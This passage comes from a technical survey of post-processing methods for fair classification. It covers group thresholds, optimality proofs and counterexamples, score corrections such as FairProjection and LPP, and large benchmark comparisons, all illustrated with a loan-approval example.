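Even a small shift in the logit is hard to reproduce by multiplying. Suppose the retrained model's logit is the frozen model's logit minus 0.3. An additive correction needs one constant, but a multiplicative factor would have to be −29 for a person with a frozen logit of 0.01 and +31 for a person at −0.01. Copying only the decisions is easier, since the factor then has to be negative for frozen logits between 0 and 0.3 and positive elsewhere. A linear factor can't do even that, because the people who need a negative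 factor lie between two flat boundaries and a linear factor changes sign at only one.

A shortage of data can be the tighter limit if the bank knows the group or outcome of only a few people. The correction's objective also matters when it is to stay close to the frozen scores, except in the linear models that the theorem of Ţifrea and colleagues covers.

### When the score and the group are enough

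A group threshold is much less flexible, since it treats people with the same score and group alike. Hardt and colleagues proved that this restriction does not worsen the result if the score is Bayes-optimal, meaning it equals the true probability of the favourable outcome given all the features and the group.

The proof converts any fair classifier, however it uses the features, into an equally good rule that uses only the score and group. For each applicant, the new rule picks a random person with the same score and group and copies the fair classifier's decision for that person. Suppose the fair classifier accepts half the members of group A with a score of 0.45. The new rule also accepts half of them, though perhaps a different half. Because the score is Bayes-optimal, 45% of either half would repay. The new rule therefore has the same acceptance and error rates in each group as the fair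 classifier, the same overall accuracy, and the same result on any fairness criterion computed from those rates.

No real score is exactly Bayes-optimal, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the damage from an imperfect one. For equalized odds and equal opportunity, the best correction of a score R satisfies

expected loss ≤ lowest possible fair loss + 2√2 · d,

where d measures how far R is from the Bayes-optimal score. To find d, one takes the members of one group with one true outcome, such as good payers in group A, and compares the shares that the two scores place above a cut-off. The largest difference, over all cut-offs, groups and outcomes, is d. If d is 0.02, the correction loses at most about 0.057, or nearly six percentage points when the loss is the error rate.

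A bank can't compute d, because it doesn't know the true probabilities. Scores that are right on average can still be very far from Bayes-optimal. For example, a model could give each applicant the average repayment rate of their group and ignore everything else about them. The definition also includes the group among the inputs, so a frozen model trained without it may not be Bayes-optimal even with unlimited data.

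### A counterexample and the reply to it

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a case in which correcting the best available classifier makes it useless. The version below uses one value of the paper's parameter and recasts the feature as a credit record.

| Group | Record | Would repay | Would default | True probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
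| A | Good | 8 | 18 | 0.31 |
| A | Bad | 2 | 72 | 0.03 |
| B | Good | 72 | 2 | 0.97 |
| B | Bad | 18 | 8 | 0.69 |

The record matches the outcome for 80% of people, and the group matches it for 90%. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier therefore ignores the record, accepting everybody in B and refusing everybody in A. It is 90% accurate, but its true positive rate is 1 in B and 0 in A. A correction that receives only this classifier's answer and the group has no information about the record, so it can satisfy equalized odds only by accepting the same share of both groups at random, which is 50% accurate. A classifier that follows the record instead is 80% accurate and satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups.

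Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, reply that their correction takes a score as input, whereas Woodworth and colleagues assumed access only to binary predictions. They are right about this example, because applying cut-offs of 0.2 for group A and 0.8 for group B to the true probabilities in the last column accepts exactly the people with good records. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) also treats the positive result for scores and the negative result for binary predictions as complementary.

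But the reply doesn't cover another example from Woodworth and colleagues, in which the frozen model does produce a score. The model is linear, and its weights may not exceed a fixed total, which is 0.3 with the numbers above. Since the group predicts repayment slightly better than the record, the model with the smallest squared error puts all its weight on the group, giving everybody in A a score of 0.35 and everybody in B a score of 0.65. These scores carry no information about the record, so no choice of cut-offs can recover it. A fair model within the same limit would put all its weight on the record and have a mean squared error of 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the best correction. The same thing happens if the model may use only one feature. Limits of this kind are common in practice because they keep models simple and reduce overfitting.

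An all-features correction avoids this problem. Suppose it uses both the record and the group, and training keeps its scores as close as possible to the frozen ones while enforcing equalized odds on the corrected scores. It then gives everyone with a good record a score of 0.57, the average frozen score for such people, and everyone else 0.43. With a cut-off of 0.5, it is 80% accurate again, and training has used the true outcomes only to enforce equalized odds.

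Such cases are ruled out within a class of models if the frozen score is multicalibrated with respect to that class. Roughly, this means that no model in the class can pick out people with the same score whose actual repayment rate differs from it. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) cites a 2023 proof by Globus-Harris and colleagues that post-processing such a score matches retraining within the class. The score in the example doesn't meet this condition. Even if the bank raised group B's score from 0.65 to its true repayment rate of 0.90, the record would still split the group into people who repay 97% of the time and people who repay 69% of the time. A bank with enough outcome data can look for such splits before deciding to correct only the score.

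Woodworth and colleagues found a case with no such loss themselves, by weakening the criterion and removing the limit on the weights. Equalized correlations constrains only covariances:

cov(R, A) · var(Y) = cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, A),

where R is the score, A the group and Y the outcome. For linear models, the most accurate predictor that satisfies it, by squared error, is a function of the unconstrained predictor and the group. In the example, with every variable coded as +1 or −1, the unconstrained predictor is 0.28 × record + 0.67 × group. The correction removes the group term and stretches the remainder to 0.6 × record, which is the best linear predictor under the criterion. In general, though, equal correlations don't guarantee equal error rates once the bank applies a cut-off. They do guarantee equalized odds if all the variables are jointly normal.

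Some classifiers return only a predicted label. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, corrected such labels in 117 synthetic datasets with three possible outcomes. When they minimised the plain error rate, 30% of the corrected classifiers stopped predicting at least one outcome. Giving more weight to rare combinations of group and outcome cut this to 0.2% but reduced overall accuracy.

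### The best group thresholds under demographic parity

If the scores are true probabilities, the most accurate rule under demographic parity is a separate cut-off for each group, and its formula is short. Accepting an applicant with score η is right with probability η, and refusing is right with probability 1 − η. Acceptance therefore adds 2η − 1 expected correct decisions, which is negative for scores below 0.5. Acceptance also moves the group's acceptance rate, by an amount proportional to 1/p, where p is the group's share of the population. If t is the price, in accuracy, of a unit of difference between the two rates, the bank should accept an applicant when

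2η − 1 > s·t/p,

with s = +1 for one group and −1 for the other. Solving for η and converting to a logit gives the cut-off

log((p + s·t)/(p − s·t)).

At t = 0 both cut-offs are zero, as in the frozen model. Suppose t is −0.1, group A has a share of 0.3 and s = +1, and group B has a share of 0.7 and s = −1. Group A's cut-off is then log(0.2/0.4), or about −0.69, which corresponds to a score of 0.33. Group B's is log(0.8/0.6), or about +0.29, which corresponds to a score of 0.57.

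The smaller group's cut-off moves further because each decision in that group changes its rate more. Among 1,000 applicants, 300 belong to A and 700 to B. Accepting one more person in A raises A's rate by a third of a percentage point, while refusing one more person in B lowers B's rate by a seventh of a point. At the new cut-offs, each additional acceptance in A loses a third of a correct decision on average, and each additional refusal in B loses a seventh. Closing the gap by one more point takes three acceptances in A or seven refusals in B, and either loses one correct decision on average. If these losses differed, the bank could reach the same gap with fewer errors by making more changes in one group and fewer in the other.

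This optimal rule is an additive correction that depends only on the group, adding 0.69 to every logit in A and subtracting 0.29 from every logit in B. A rescaling factor that depended only on the group could not have the same effect, because a positive factor would change no decisions and a negative one would reverse every decision in that group.

To apply the rule, a bank estimates the logits and the group shares, then searches for the t closest to zero that brings the gap within its tolerance. As Sakata and Fukuchi point out, the gap moves in one direction as t grows, so a binary search finds this t in a few passes over the stored scores. The bank can specify the permitted gap directly. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints* (2024) contrasts this with adversarial training, where the user can only vary the adversary's strength and see what gap results.

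The formula assumes that few people share exactly the same score. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic give an example in which many do. Scaled to 120 people, it has one group with 20 people who score 1 and 30 who score 0, and another with 40 people who score 0.5 and 30 who score 0. The best fair rule accepts the 20 people who score 1 and are certain to pay. They make up 40% of their group, so the rule must also accept 40% of the other group, or 28 of its 70 people. A cut-off can only accept all 40 people who score 0.5 or none of them, so the bank has to choose 28 of them by lot.

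Sakata and Fukuchi also worked out how much accuracy a bank recovers by relaxing parity. If t goes from −0.1 to −0.05, group A's cut-off rises from a score of 0.33 to 0.42, and the bank stops accepting people in group A who score between the two. Each refusal adds between 0.17 and 0.33 expected correct decisions. A similar but smaller gain comes from the people in group B whom the bank now accepts. Accuracy therefore recovers fastest when many applicants score close to the cut-offs that the strictest parity requires. For this reason, their method trains the model's internal representation to place people near the boundary of the fairest classifier.

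A bank may want to satisfy several criteria at once. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) considers demographic parity and equalized odds together with predictive parity, which requires that the same share of accepted people repay in each group. The original bank fails this third criterion, since 24 of the 30 people it accepted in A would repay (80%) and 45 of the 50 in B (90%). Satisfying all three exactly is generally impossible, so the paper allows a small gap in each.

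The method searches over the pairs of true and false positive rates that each group can reach with randomised cut-offs, rather than over classifiers. Predictive parity complicates the search because it involves a ratio of these rates. Fixing the value around which the groups' ratios must lie makes the condition linear, so the method solves a linear program for each value in a grid. It then randomises between cut-offs so as to change as few of the frozen model's decisions as possible.

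### Corrections derived from an optimisation problem

RBMD and FRAPPÉ choose the form of the correction in advance and learn its parameters in training. Other methods derive the best form mathematically from a frozen score and a fairness constraint.

FairProjection, the group-aware competitor to FRAPPÉ in the previous section, looks for the scores closest to the frozen ones among those that satisfy the constraint. *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) proves that the solution multiplies the probability of each class by a factor, with the factors set so that the new probabilities add to 1. Suppose the favourable outcome has a probability of 0.45, and its factor is 1.5 times that of the unfavourable outcome. The two new probabilities are then in the ratio 0.675 to 0.55, so the favourable outcome's new probability is about 0.55.

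FairProjection's multiplication is a different operation from RBMD's. With two classes, and the KL divergence as the measure of distance, FairProjection multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities, which makes it an additive correction to the logit. Multiplying the ratio by 1.5, for example, adds log 1.5, or 0.41. If the group is one of its inputs and the criterion is demographic parity, FairProjection adds the same amount for every member of a group, as group thresholds do.

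However, the amounts can differ from the optimal ones because FairProjection constrains average scores rather than decisions. If everyone in group A scores 0.4, and half of group B scores 0.8 and the other half 0, both groups average 0.4. A bank with a cut-off of 0.5 would still accept nobody in A and half of B.

In return, the correction can be calculated quickly and stably. It requires only a small set of numbers, found by solving a convex problem with a unique solution, so there is no need to balance a classifier against an adversary as in adversarial training. On 1.4 million Brazilian exam records, FairProjection took 11.6 minutes including training the base model, or 1.6 minutes without it. Reductions, which retrains the classifier repeatedly, took 224 minutes. Alghamdi and colleagues warn that performance may degrade as the number of groups, classes and constraints grows.

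Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, measure distance by cross-entropy, with the frozen score r in place of the true outcome, as Eberhard and colleagues later did. Instead of training a model to make the adjustment, they solve for the new score directly:

r′ = (1 + μ − √((1 + μ)² − 4rμ)) / (2μ).

Here μ is the penalty that the fairness constraint places on raising a person's score. A positive μ lowers the score, a negative μ raises it, and zero leaves it unchanged. With μ at −0.5, scores of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.95 become 0.09, 0.57 and 0.97, and the bank would now accept anyone whose frozen score exceeded 0.375. People with the same μ keep the same ranking by score, unlike people who share a negative factor in RBMD.

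When the goal is equal average scores across groups, μ depends only on the group, or on the group's estimated probability if the group is unknown. The formula for μ divides by the group's share, so smaller groups again get larger adjustments. Like FairProjection, the method constrains average scores, so decision rates may still differ between groups.

Linear post-processing (LPP), which was compared with RBMD on Law School and COMPAS, applies to decisions directly. Xian and Zhao show that its weighted sum of group probabilities acts as a fairness adjustment. The optimal fair classifier adds this adjustment to the expected error of each possible decision and picks the decision with the lowest total. For demographic parity with known groups, adjustments of −1/3 for accepting someone in A and +1/7 for accepting someone in B reproduce the cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.57 derived above.

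Equal opportunity compares the good payers in A with the good payers in B. The bank doesn't know who is a good payer, so it multiplies the charge by the applicant's probability of repaying, which is the score η. With a charge of −0.5 for each good payer accepted in A, accepting an applicant from A costs (1 − η) − 0.5η and refusing costs η, so the bank accepts anyone in A with a score above 0.4.

Xian and Zhao's error analysis of LPP shows that errors in the estimated group probabilities can leave disparity behind, while errors in the frozen score reduce accuracy. A poor score reduces accuracy more when the tolerance is strict, which may be one reason corrected models often lose accuracy sharply near full parity. Xian and Zhao also criticise methods that minimise a distance from the frozen scores, such as FairProjection and FRAPPÉ, arguing that the closest fair scores need not give the most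 accurate fair decisions.

### How much data the guarantees need

Optimality with known probabilities does not guarantee much with a finite sample. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic call their own correction near-optimal. It uses a cut-off for each group and randomises decisions in a band of width γ above it. They prove that its error rate exceeds the best fair one by at most

2γ + 8(2 + 1/γ)/N^(1/3) + 2 × (average error of the frozen score) + a term that shrinks with N,

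where N is the number of people used to fit the correction. Even with a million people and the most favourable γ, 0.2, the first two terms add up to 0.96. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is nearly empty at that size. It does show that the correction approaches the optimum as the data grow and the frozen score approaches the true probabilities, but the case for using it on a real dataset has to come from experiments.

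Fairness is easier to guarantee than accuracy, and a correction's simplicity helps to guarantee it. Woodworth and colleagues proved that a model trained to equalise error rates on its training data can still be unfair on new people, and that the possible disparity grows with the complexity of the class of models. A correction based on binary predictions and the group sets only four probabilities, so its disparity on new people doesn't depend on how complex the base model is. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend training with an approximate fairness constraint on half the data and correcting the result on the other half.

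Correcting the outputs after training loses little accuracy if training has already removed most of the disparity. If the false positive and false negative rates each differ between the groups by at most α, correcting binary predictions to exact equalized odds raises the overall error rate by at most α. The original bank's largest gap was 0.15, so the correction could lower its accuracy by at most 15 percentage points. It lowered accuracy by four points, from 79% to 75%.

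Retraining also has a theoretical limit, which makes the counterexample a weaker argument for it. Woodworth and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can always match, even approximately, the best linear classifier that has equal error rates across groups. Retraining may therefore also fail to find the fair classifier that a correction misses.

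Theory supports correction more strongly for regression than for classification. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that a post-processing algorithm can be minimax optimal under demographic parity, meaning that no other fair method has a smaller worst-case error with the same amount of data. Someone who needs fair predictions of a quantity, such as an insurance claim, can therefore build the best ordinary model and correct it afterwards. For classification, the formula of Xian and colleagues gives the lowest attainable error when the true probabilities are known, but Sakata and Fukuchi describe a complete characterisation of the trade-off as an open problem.

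## What do large comparisons on tabular data show?

Newer methods have yet to beat group thresholds at equalising error rates on tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as census records. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, most of them with a fairness method. The most accurate model, with group thresholds applied, matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity. Researchers had tried to improve on group thresholds in hundreds of papers since 2016, but two common errors distorted their comparisons.

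### Unequal strictness and unequal models

The first error is to compare methods that remove different amounts of disparity. Retraining usually leaves some, while the standard software for group thresholds removes all of it. Removing all of it can lower accuracy much more than removing most of it, as an example from Cruz and Hardt's conference talk shows. They measure disparity as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. Their ordinary model was 80.1% accurate with a disparity of 44 percentage points. Group thresholds cut the disparity to 5 points at 79.9% accuracy, but removing the last 5 points lowered accuracy to 77.6%.

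Suppose a retrained model is 78.5% accurate with a disparity of 5 points. It looks 0.9 points better than the strict thresholds, but it is 1.4 points less accurate than thresholds that allow the same disparity.

Removing the last few points of disparity reduces accuracy so much because exact equality limits every group to the performance achievable for the group the model predicts worst. If a small disparity is allowed, each group can stay near its own best combination of true and false positive rates, often without randomisation. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted disparity. It chooses each group's rates from those that randomised thresholds can reach, minimising the total loss from errors while keeping the difference between any two groups within the permitted amount.

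The second error is to compare methods that start from different models. If a researcher retrains a strong model for fairness and applies group cut-offs to a weak one, the retrained model may perform better only because its predictions were more accurate to begin with. Cruz and Hardt correct for this with "unprocessing", which takes the scores of a model trained for fairness and chooses the group cut-offs that maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This gives the most accurate classifier that group cut-offs on those scores can produce, which can be compared directly with an ordinary model.

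For example, suppose an ordinary model, A, has 80% accuracy and a disparity of 30 points, while a retrained model, B, has 78% accuracy and a disparity of 5 points. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 79%, A has the better scores, and thresholds on them should be at least as accurate as B at a disparity of 5 points. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to 82%, B has the better scores, but we would still need to check whether thresholds on them do as well as B itself.

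Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model. When a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of repayment in every group, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the most accurate cut-off is 0.5 for everyone. Training for fairness shifts some groups' scores away from these probabilities, and unprocessing moves the cut-offs to compensate. On the Census income task, Cruz and Hardt applied unprocessing to models from the two best retraining methods and got about the same accuracy and disparity as with ordinary models. Retraining had evidently changed who was accepted without making the scores much more or less informative.

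### The 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt combined four kinds of model (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods, wherever the software allowed it.

| Fairness method | How it works | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 4 |
| Learned fair representations | Re-encodes the data to hide the group | 4 |
| Correlation remover | Removes the features' linear correlation with the group | 4 |
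| Exponentiated gradient | Retrains repeatedly on reweighted data | 4 |
| Grid search | Retrains over a grid of weights | 3 |
| FairGBM | Adds fairness constraints to boosted trees | 1 |

They trained each of the 20 pairings with 50 random choices of settings, giving 1,000 models per scenario. Five of the 11 scenarios were the ACS tasks with four racial groups, and five were the same tasks with only white and Black people. The last used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US health survey, to predict who would use medical services at least ten times in a year.

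For each ACS task, they trained on 60% of the data and kept 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They unprocessed all 1,000 models on the validation data and picked the most accurate, whatever its disparity. They then computed group thresholds for this model at each disparity limit, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on the test data.

No model did better than the thresholds in any scenario, allowing for 95% confidence intervals. This is strong evidence because each scenario compared hundreds of models from the other methods with thresholds on a single model chosen without regard to fairness. Among the other methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best trade-offs between accuracy and disparity. Learned fair representations could reach low disparity, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

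However, most of the evidence comes from the five tasks with four racial groups. With only two groups, the most accurate model had a disparity below 10 points on four of the five tasks, and below 1 point on two of them, before any correction, so a fairness method had little disparity left to remove. The health survey has only 49,075 records and wide confidence intervals, so a real difference between methods could have gone unnoticed.

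Setting thresholds was also much faster. Once the scores were available, solving the linear program usually took a few seconds. Exponentiated gradient and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long as training ordinary boosted trees.

### What if the most accurate model was already trained for fairness?

On three of the five ACS tasks with four groups, the most accurate model came from a fairness method. It was boosted trees with the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and boosted trees with grid search for changes of address. For income and public health insurance, it was an unconstrained model. Cruz and Hardt nevertheless advise taking the best unconstrained model and setting group thresholds on it.

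The larger number of models trained for fairness explains this as well as any improvement in scores from the training itself. Each task had 50 ordinary boosted-tree models and 250 trained with a fairness method. If all 300 were equally good, a fairness method would come first on about four tasks out of five, and it came first on three. Some fairness methods reached higher test accuracy than ordinary boosted trees. Cruz and Hardt suggest that this may be because those methods used far more computing. They also cite research in which fairness constraints helped models learn from noisy labels.

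On those three tasks, however, the thresholds were applied to a model that a bank with only an ordinary classifier would not have. Thresholds on the best ordinary model would probably do nearly as well, but the comparison does not show this directly.

### Were the retrained models given race?

Group thresholds use a person's race for every decision. If the retrained models did not also have race as an input, the thresholds may have performed better partly because they used this extra information.

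Cruz and Hardt do not say whether race was among the features. The documentation for their software includes a worked example from their research group, socialfoundations' *Achieving equalized odds on real-world ACS data (ACSIncome)*. Its code keeps race among the features by default, though users can remove it with an option called "unawareness". The study probably kept race too, but the example is not the study's own code.

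Withholding race would not necessarily have made the retrained models less accurate, since Höltgen and Oliver (2025) show, in theory and in experiments, that leaving group membership out of a model can reduce discrimination without reducing accuracy. But a model that is not given race cannot treat two people with otherwise identical features differently by race, as group thresholds can. The theorem that thresholds on a near-perfect score are near-optimal also assumes that the score takes the group into account.

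The study compares other methods only with thresholds that depend on a person's group, so a lender that is not allowed to use race in loan decisions cannot apply its main result.

The worked example uses thresholds to correct a random forest on the income task, with a permitted disparity of 5 points. The program used all 5 points, setting the true positive rate at 70.2% for white and Asian people and at 65.2% for Black people and those of other races. When the thresholds were applied to new people in the test data, disparity fell from 35.5 points to 8.1, still above the limit. Accuracy was 79.90%, compared with 80.21% for the best single cut-off.

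Small groups probably explain the excess. The data used to set the thresholds contained 259,521 white people but only 12,570 people of other races, and only people with high incomes count towards the true positive rate. An owner who has to keep disparity below a fixed limit should therefore aim for a stricter limit and check the result on data not used to set the thresholds.

### What the result leaves open for learned corrections

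Cruz and Hardt did not test learned rescaling, additive correction, or adversarial training. They also tested only equalized odds. A method that does worse than group thresholds on equalized odds could still do better on demographic parity, or when group membership is unknown.

They think thresholds did well because boosted trees, trained on large tables, already give scores close to the true probabilities. If so, a correction that uses all the features and group membership can add little, because the score already reflects almost everything it could learn. The counterexamples of Woodworth and colleagues depend on scores that lack useful information, and no such scores appeared in the 11 scenarios.

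But a bank with a frozen model usually has only that model, not the best of 1,000. If that model is mediocre, a retrained one may beat thresholds applied to it simply by predicting better. The study supports this, because in the pairs of models that Cruz and Hardt examined, the one with more accurate scores stayed ahead at every level of disparity. The result is therefore a reason to find a good model before correcting it, but it is little evidence about how best to correct a poor one. A correction that uses all the features could recover information that a poor model's score lacks.

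### Training a model so that correction costs less

Sakata and Fukuchi consider it inefficient to post-process an ordinary model, so they train the model for later correction with group thresholds. They call their method Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB).

GFB trains a separate network for each group. The early layers turn the features into an internal representation, and the last two layers turn that representation into a logit. The last layers learn only to predict the outcome. The early layers minimise

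(1 − λ) × (distance to the strictest cut-off) + λ × (prediction loss).

The strictest cut-off is the one that exact demographic parity would require for the person's group. The distance counts only people whose logits lie between that cut-off and zero, because only their outcomes change as the bank moves from no constraint to full parity. In the earlier example, group A's strictest cut-off was −0.69. A person at −0.2 adds 0.49 to the distance and a person at −0.6 adds 0.09, while a person at −1 adds nothing, since the bank refuses them either way. The cut-off depends on everyone's logits, so training also has to account for how it moves.

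This makes accuracy recover faster but does not guarantee better accuracy overall, because accuracy at exact parity is a separate term that could fall. Group thresholds are already optimal when applied to true probabilities, so GFB can help only to the extent that an ordinary model's scores differ from those probabilities.

Sakata and Fukuchi tested GFB on Adult, COMPAS and two sets of face images. They compared it with two retraining methods, EPO and FairBiNN, which need a new model for each trade-off between accuracy and disparity. They also compared it with YOTO, a single network that takes the desired trade-off as an input, and FairBayes, which sets group thresholds on ordinarily trained networks. Each method had ten trade-off settings and five runs.

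Their main measure is hypervolume, the area of the accuracy-disparity plot where a method has a point at least as good on both accuracy and disparity. Larger is better. A second measure, inverted hypervolume, is larger when some settings give poor results. Both use rescaled axes, so a difference of 0.01 is not one percentage point of accuracy.

| | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
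| Hypervolume, Adult | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.649 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Hypervolume, COMPAS | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.644 | 0.760 | 0.816 |
| Inverted hypervolume, Adult | 0.480 | 0.351 | 0.431 | 0.253 | 0.251 |
| Inverted hypervolume, COMPAS | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.366 | 0.172 | 0.140 |
| Training time on Adult, seconds | 115 per setting | 102 per setting | 79 | 75 | 107 |

On Adult, plain group thresholds did better than both retraining methods, which contradicts the view that post-processing is inefficient. On COMPAS, both retraining methods had a larger hypervolume than FairBayes, by 0.06 and 0.08. But FairBayes had a standard deviation of 0.08 across runs, as large as the bigger of these gaps, and it had fewer poor settings than either retraining method.

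GFB only slightly outperformed FairBayes on Adult and COMPAS. On Adult, its average lead in hypervolume was 0.016, below the lower quartile of 0.020, so it must have lost at least one of the five runs by a clear margin. On COMPAS, the median lead was 0.002, practically a tie. Its gains were clearer on the face images.

FairBayes may also have been at a disadvantage because Sakata and Fukuchi trained every network with focal loss, which gives more weight to cases the model classifies poorly. Scores trained this way may not match the true probabilities, but the formula for the cut-offs requires that they do. GFB uses the same formula, but its training takes the resulting cut-offs into account.

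GFB's clearer advantage over retraining is speed. Training EPO for ten trade-offs on Adult would take about 19 minutes, while GFB trains once, in under two minutes, and then finds new cut-offs in a fraction of a second. FairBayes has the same advantage and trains even faster.

The two studies mostly measure different things. Sakata and Fukuchi tested demographic parity on neural networks, while Cruz and Hardt tested equalized odds and got their best results from boosted trees. The retraining methods they compared with thresholds also differed. Where their questions overlap, the Adult result agrees with Cruz and Hardt's findings, and the COMPAS result is too noisy to count against them. Sakata and Fukuchi's general argument for inefficiency relies on Woodworth and colleagues' counterexample for equalized odds, and they only presume that other criteria have the same problem.

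### Other benchmarks

Results for fairness methods in general were less favourable in earlier comparisons. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 methods on eight tasks with seven kinds of model, repeating each combination 50 times. Seven of the 17 were versions of three post-processing methods, including reject-option classification. Predictive performance fell significantly in 53% of cases, while fairness improved significantly in only 46%. Both got worse in 25% of cases. The best method came first in only 30% of cases.

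These figures may understate how well the methods work for someone who has chosen a criterion. Chen and colleagues judged every method on four measures of fairness, but a method that equalises acceptance rates is likely to widen some gaps in error rates. They also did not compare the methods at matched levels of disparity, so the first error that Cruz and Hardt describe applies here too.

Chen and colleagues used Fairea, which checks whether a fairness method beats a trivial one. The trivial method replaces a random share of the model's decisions with the more common outcome. In the bank example from the first section, the two outcomes are equally common, so we can use refusal. Replacing half of all decisions with refusals would cut the acceptance rates from 30% and 50% to 15% and 25%. The gap would halve, from 20 points to 10, and accuracy would fall from 79% to 64.5%. A fairness method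 that loses as much accuracy for the same reduction achieves nothing useful. However, the p-rule, which is the ratio of the two acceptance rates, would still be 0.6, so the trivial method appears to help only when fairness is measured as a difference.

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) argue that no benchmark can identify a best method until the user has specified the problem. Their benchmark covers ten methods and seven fairness criteria, on the five ACS tasks and a small school dataset. The only post-processing method among the ten is Cruz and Hardt's version of group thresholds. Four of the seven earlier benchmarks they list include no post-processing.

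The choice of correction depends partly on whether the user needs a decision or a score, and on how the user defines the groups. A loan officer who wants a fair score to weigh with other evidence can use a learned rescaling or additive correction, but not group thresholds, which produce only decisions. A bank may also want to be fair by race and, separately, by sex. The thresholds in the benchmark cannot handle two attributes separately, so the bank would have to combine them. Four races and two sexes make eight groups, and the smallest of these may have too few people for reliable cut-offs.

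Defrance and colleagues also question how benchmarks measure accuracy. If the recorded outcomes are biased, a method that removes the bias will appear to make more errors. Their school dataset of 856 students includes both people's guesses about how the students would do and how they actually did. The benchmark trains models on the guesses and tests them on the actual results. The ACS tasks have no second set of outcomes, so accuracy losses on them measure only how far a corrected model departs from the recorded outcomes.

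More recent benchmarks focus on changes to the training data. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) introduces FairPrep, a common test bed for such methods. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares all three stages of intervention on synthetic data generated with privacy protection. Among methods that change the data, reweighting cases gave the most stable and predictable improvements in fairness. Weakening the privacy protection made models more accurate overall but hardly changed how these methods compared with one another.

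### Accuracy lost and disparity removed

The table below collects the results that report both accuracy and disparity as numbers. It leaves out Sakata and Fukuchi, who show their results only as plots, and Chen and colleagues, who count cases. For equalized odds, disparity is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. Only the two rows from Eberhard and colleagues compare a correction with retraining on the same data and at nearly the same strictness. The other rows differ in their data and starting models, so they show the size of the losses but can't be used to rank the methods.

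| Method and data | Source | Accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equalized odds, gap in points** | | | |
| Group thresholds, ACS income | socialfoundations | 80.2% → 79.9% | 35.5 → 8.1 |
| Group thresholds, relaxed, example from talk | Cruz and Hardt | 80.1% → 79.9% | 44 → 5 |
| Group thresholds, strict, same example | Cruz and Hardt | 80.1% → 77.6% | 44 → 0 |
| Adversarial retraining, Adult | Zhang and colleagues | 86.0% → 84.5% | 8.2 → 1.1 |
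| **Demographic parity, gap in points** | | | |
| Retraining with a penalty on mean scores, Adult | Liu and colleagues | 85.6% → 82.4% | 16.5 → 1.3 |
| **Demographic parity, ratio of rates (1 is parity)** | | | |
| Additive correction, COMPAS | Eberhard and colleagues | 66.3% → 65.8% | 0.70 → 1.01 |
| Adversarial retraining, COMPAS | Eberhard and colleagues | 66.3% → 65.9% | 0.70 → 1.00 |
| Learned rescaling (COMMOD, one run), COMPAS | Di Gennaro and colleagues | 66% → 62% | 0.60 → 0.78 |

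## Does the correction need to know each person's group, and is that lawful?

Group thresholds require knowing every applicant's group at each decision, but a group-blind correction requires recorded groups only for training and checking. At decision time, it in effect treats each applicant according to how likely they are to belong to each group, given their features.

### The best rule when the group is unknown

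Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, worked out which of a classifier's decisions a bank should reverse if it can't see anyone's group. Two quantities matter for each applicant. The first is the confidence η, which is twice the probability that the decision is right, minus 1. It equals the number of correct decisions that the bank expects to lose by reversing this one. The second, f, measures how much the reversal narrows the gap between the groups. For demographic parity, with B as the favoured group,

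f = ±[P(B | x)/P(B) − P(A | x)/P(A)],

with a plus sign if the classifier accepts the applicant and a minus sign if it refuses. The ratio s = f/η is the bias score, the disparity removed per unit of accuracy lost. The most accurate rule reverses every decision whose bias score exceeds a threshold t, and the bank sets t as high as the permitted gap allows.

Suppose the groups are equally large and t is 5.

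| Applicant | Score | Chance of being in A | Frozen decision | η | f | Bias score | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | Refuse | 0.10 | 1.6 | 16 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.6 | Refuse | 0.10 | 0.4 | 4 | Refuse |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.9 | Refuse | 0.40 | 1.6 | 4 | Refuse |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.2 | Accept | 0.20 | 1.2 | 6 | Refuse |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.7 | Accept | 0.20 | −0.8 | −4 | Accept |

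With equal groups, this amounts to giving each applicant a personal cut-off of 0.5 − (2a − 1)/t, where a is the chance, judged from their features, of being in group A. At t = 5, the cut-off is 0.3 for someone who is certainly in A, 0.7 for someone who is certainly in B, and 0.5 for someone equally likely to be in either. If everyone's group can be determined from their features, the rule applies one threshold to each group, 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B.

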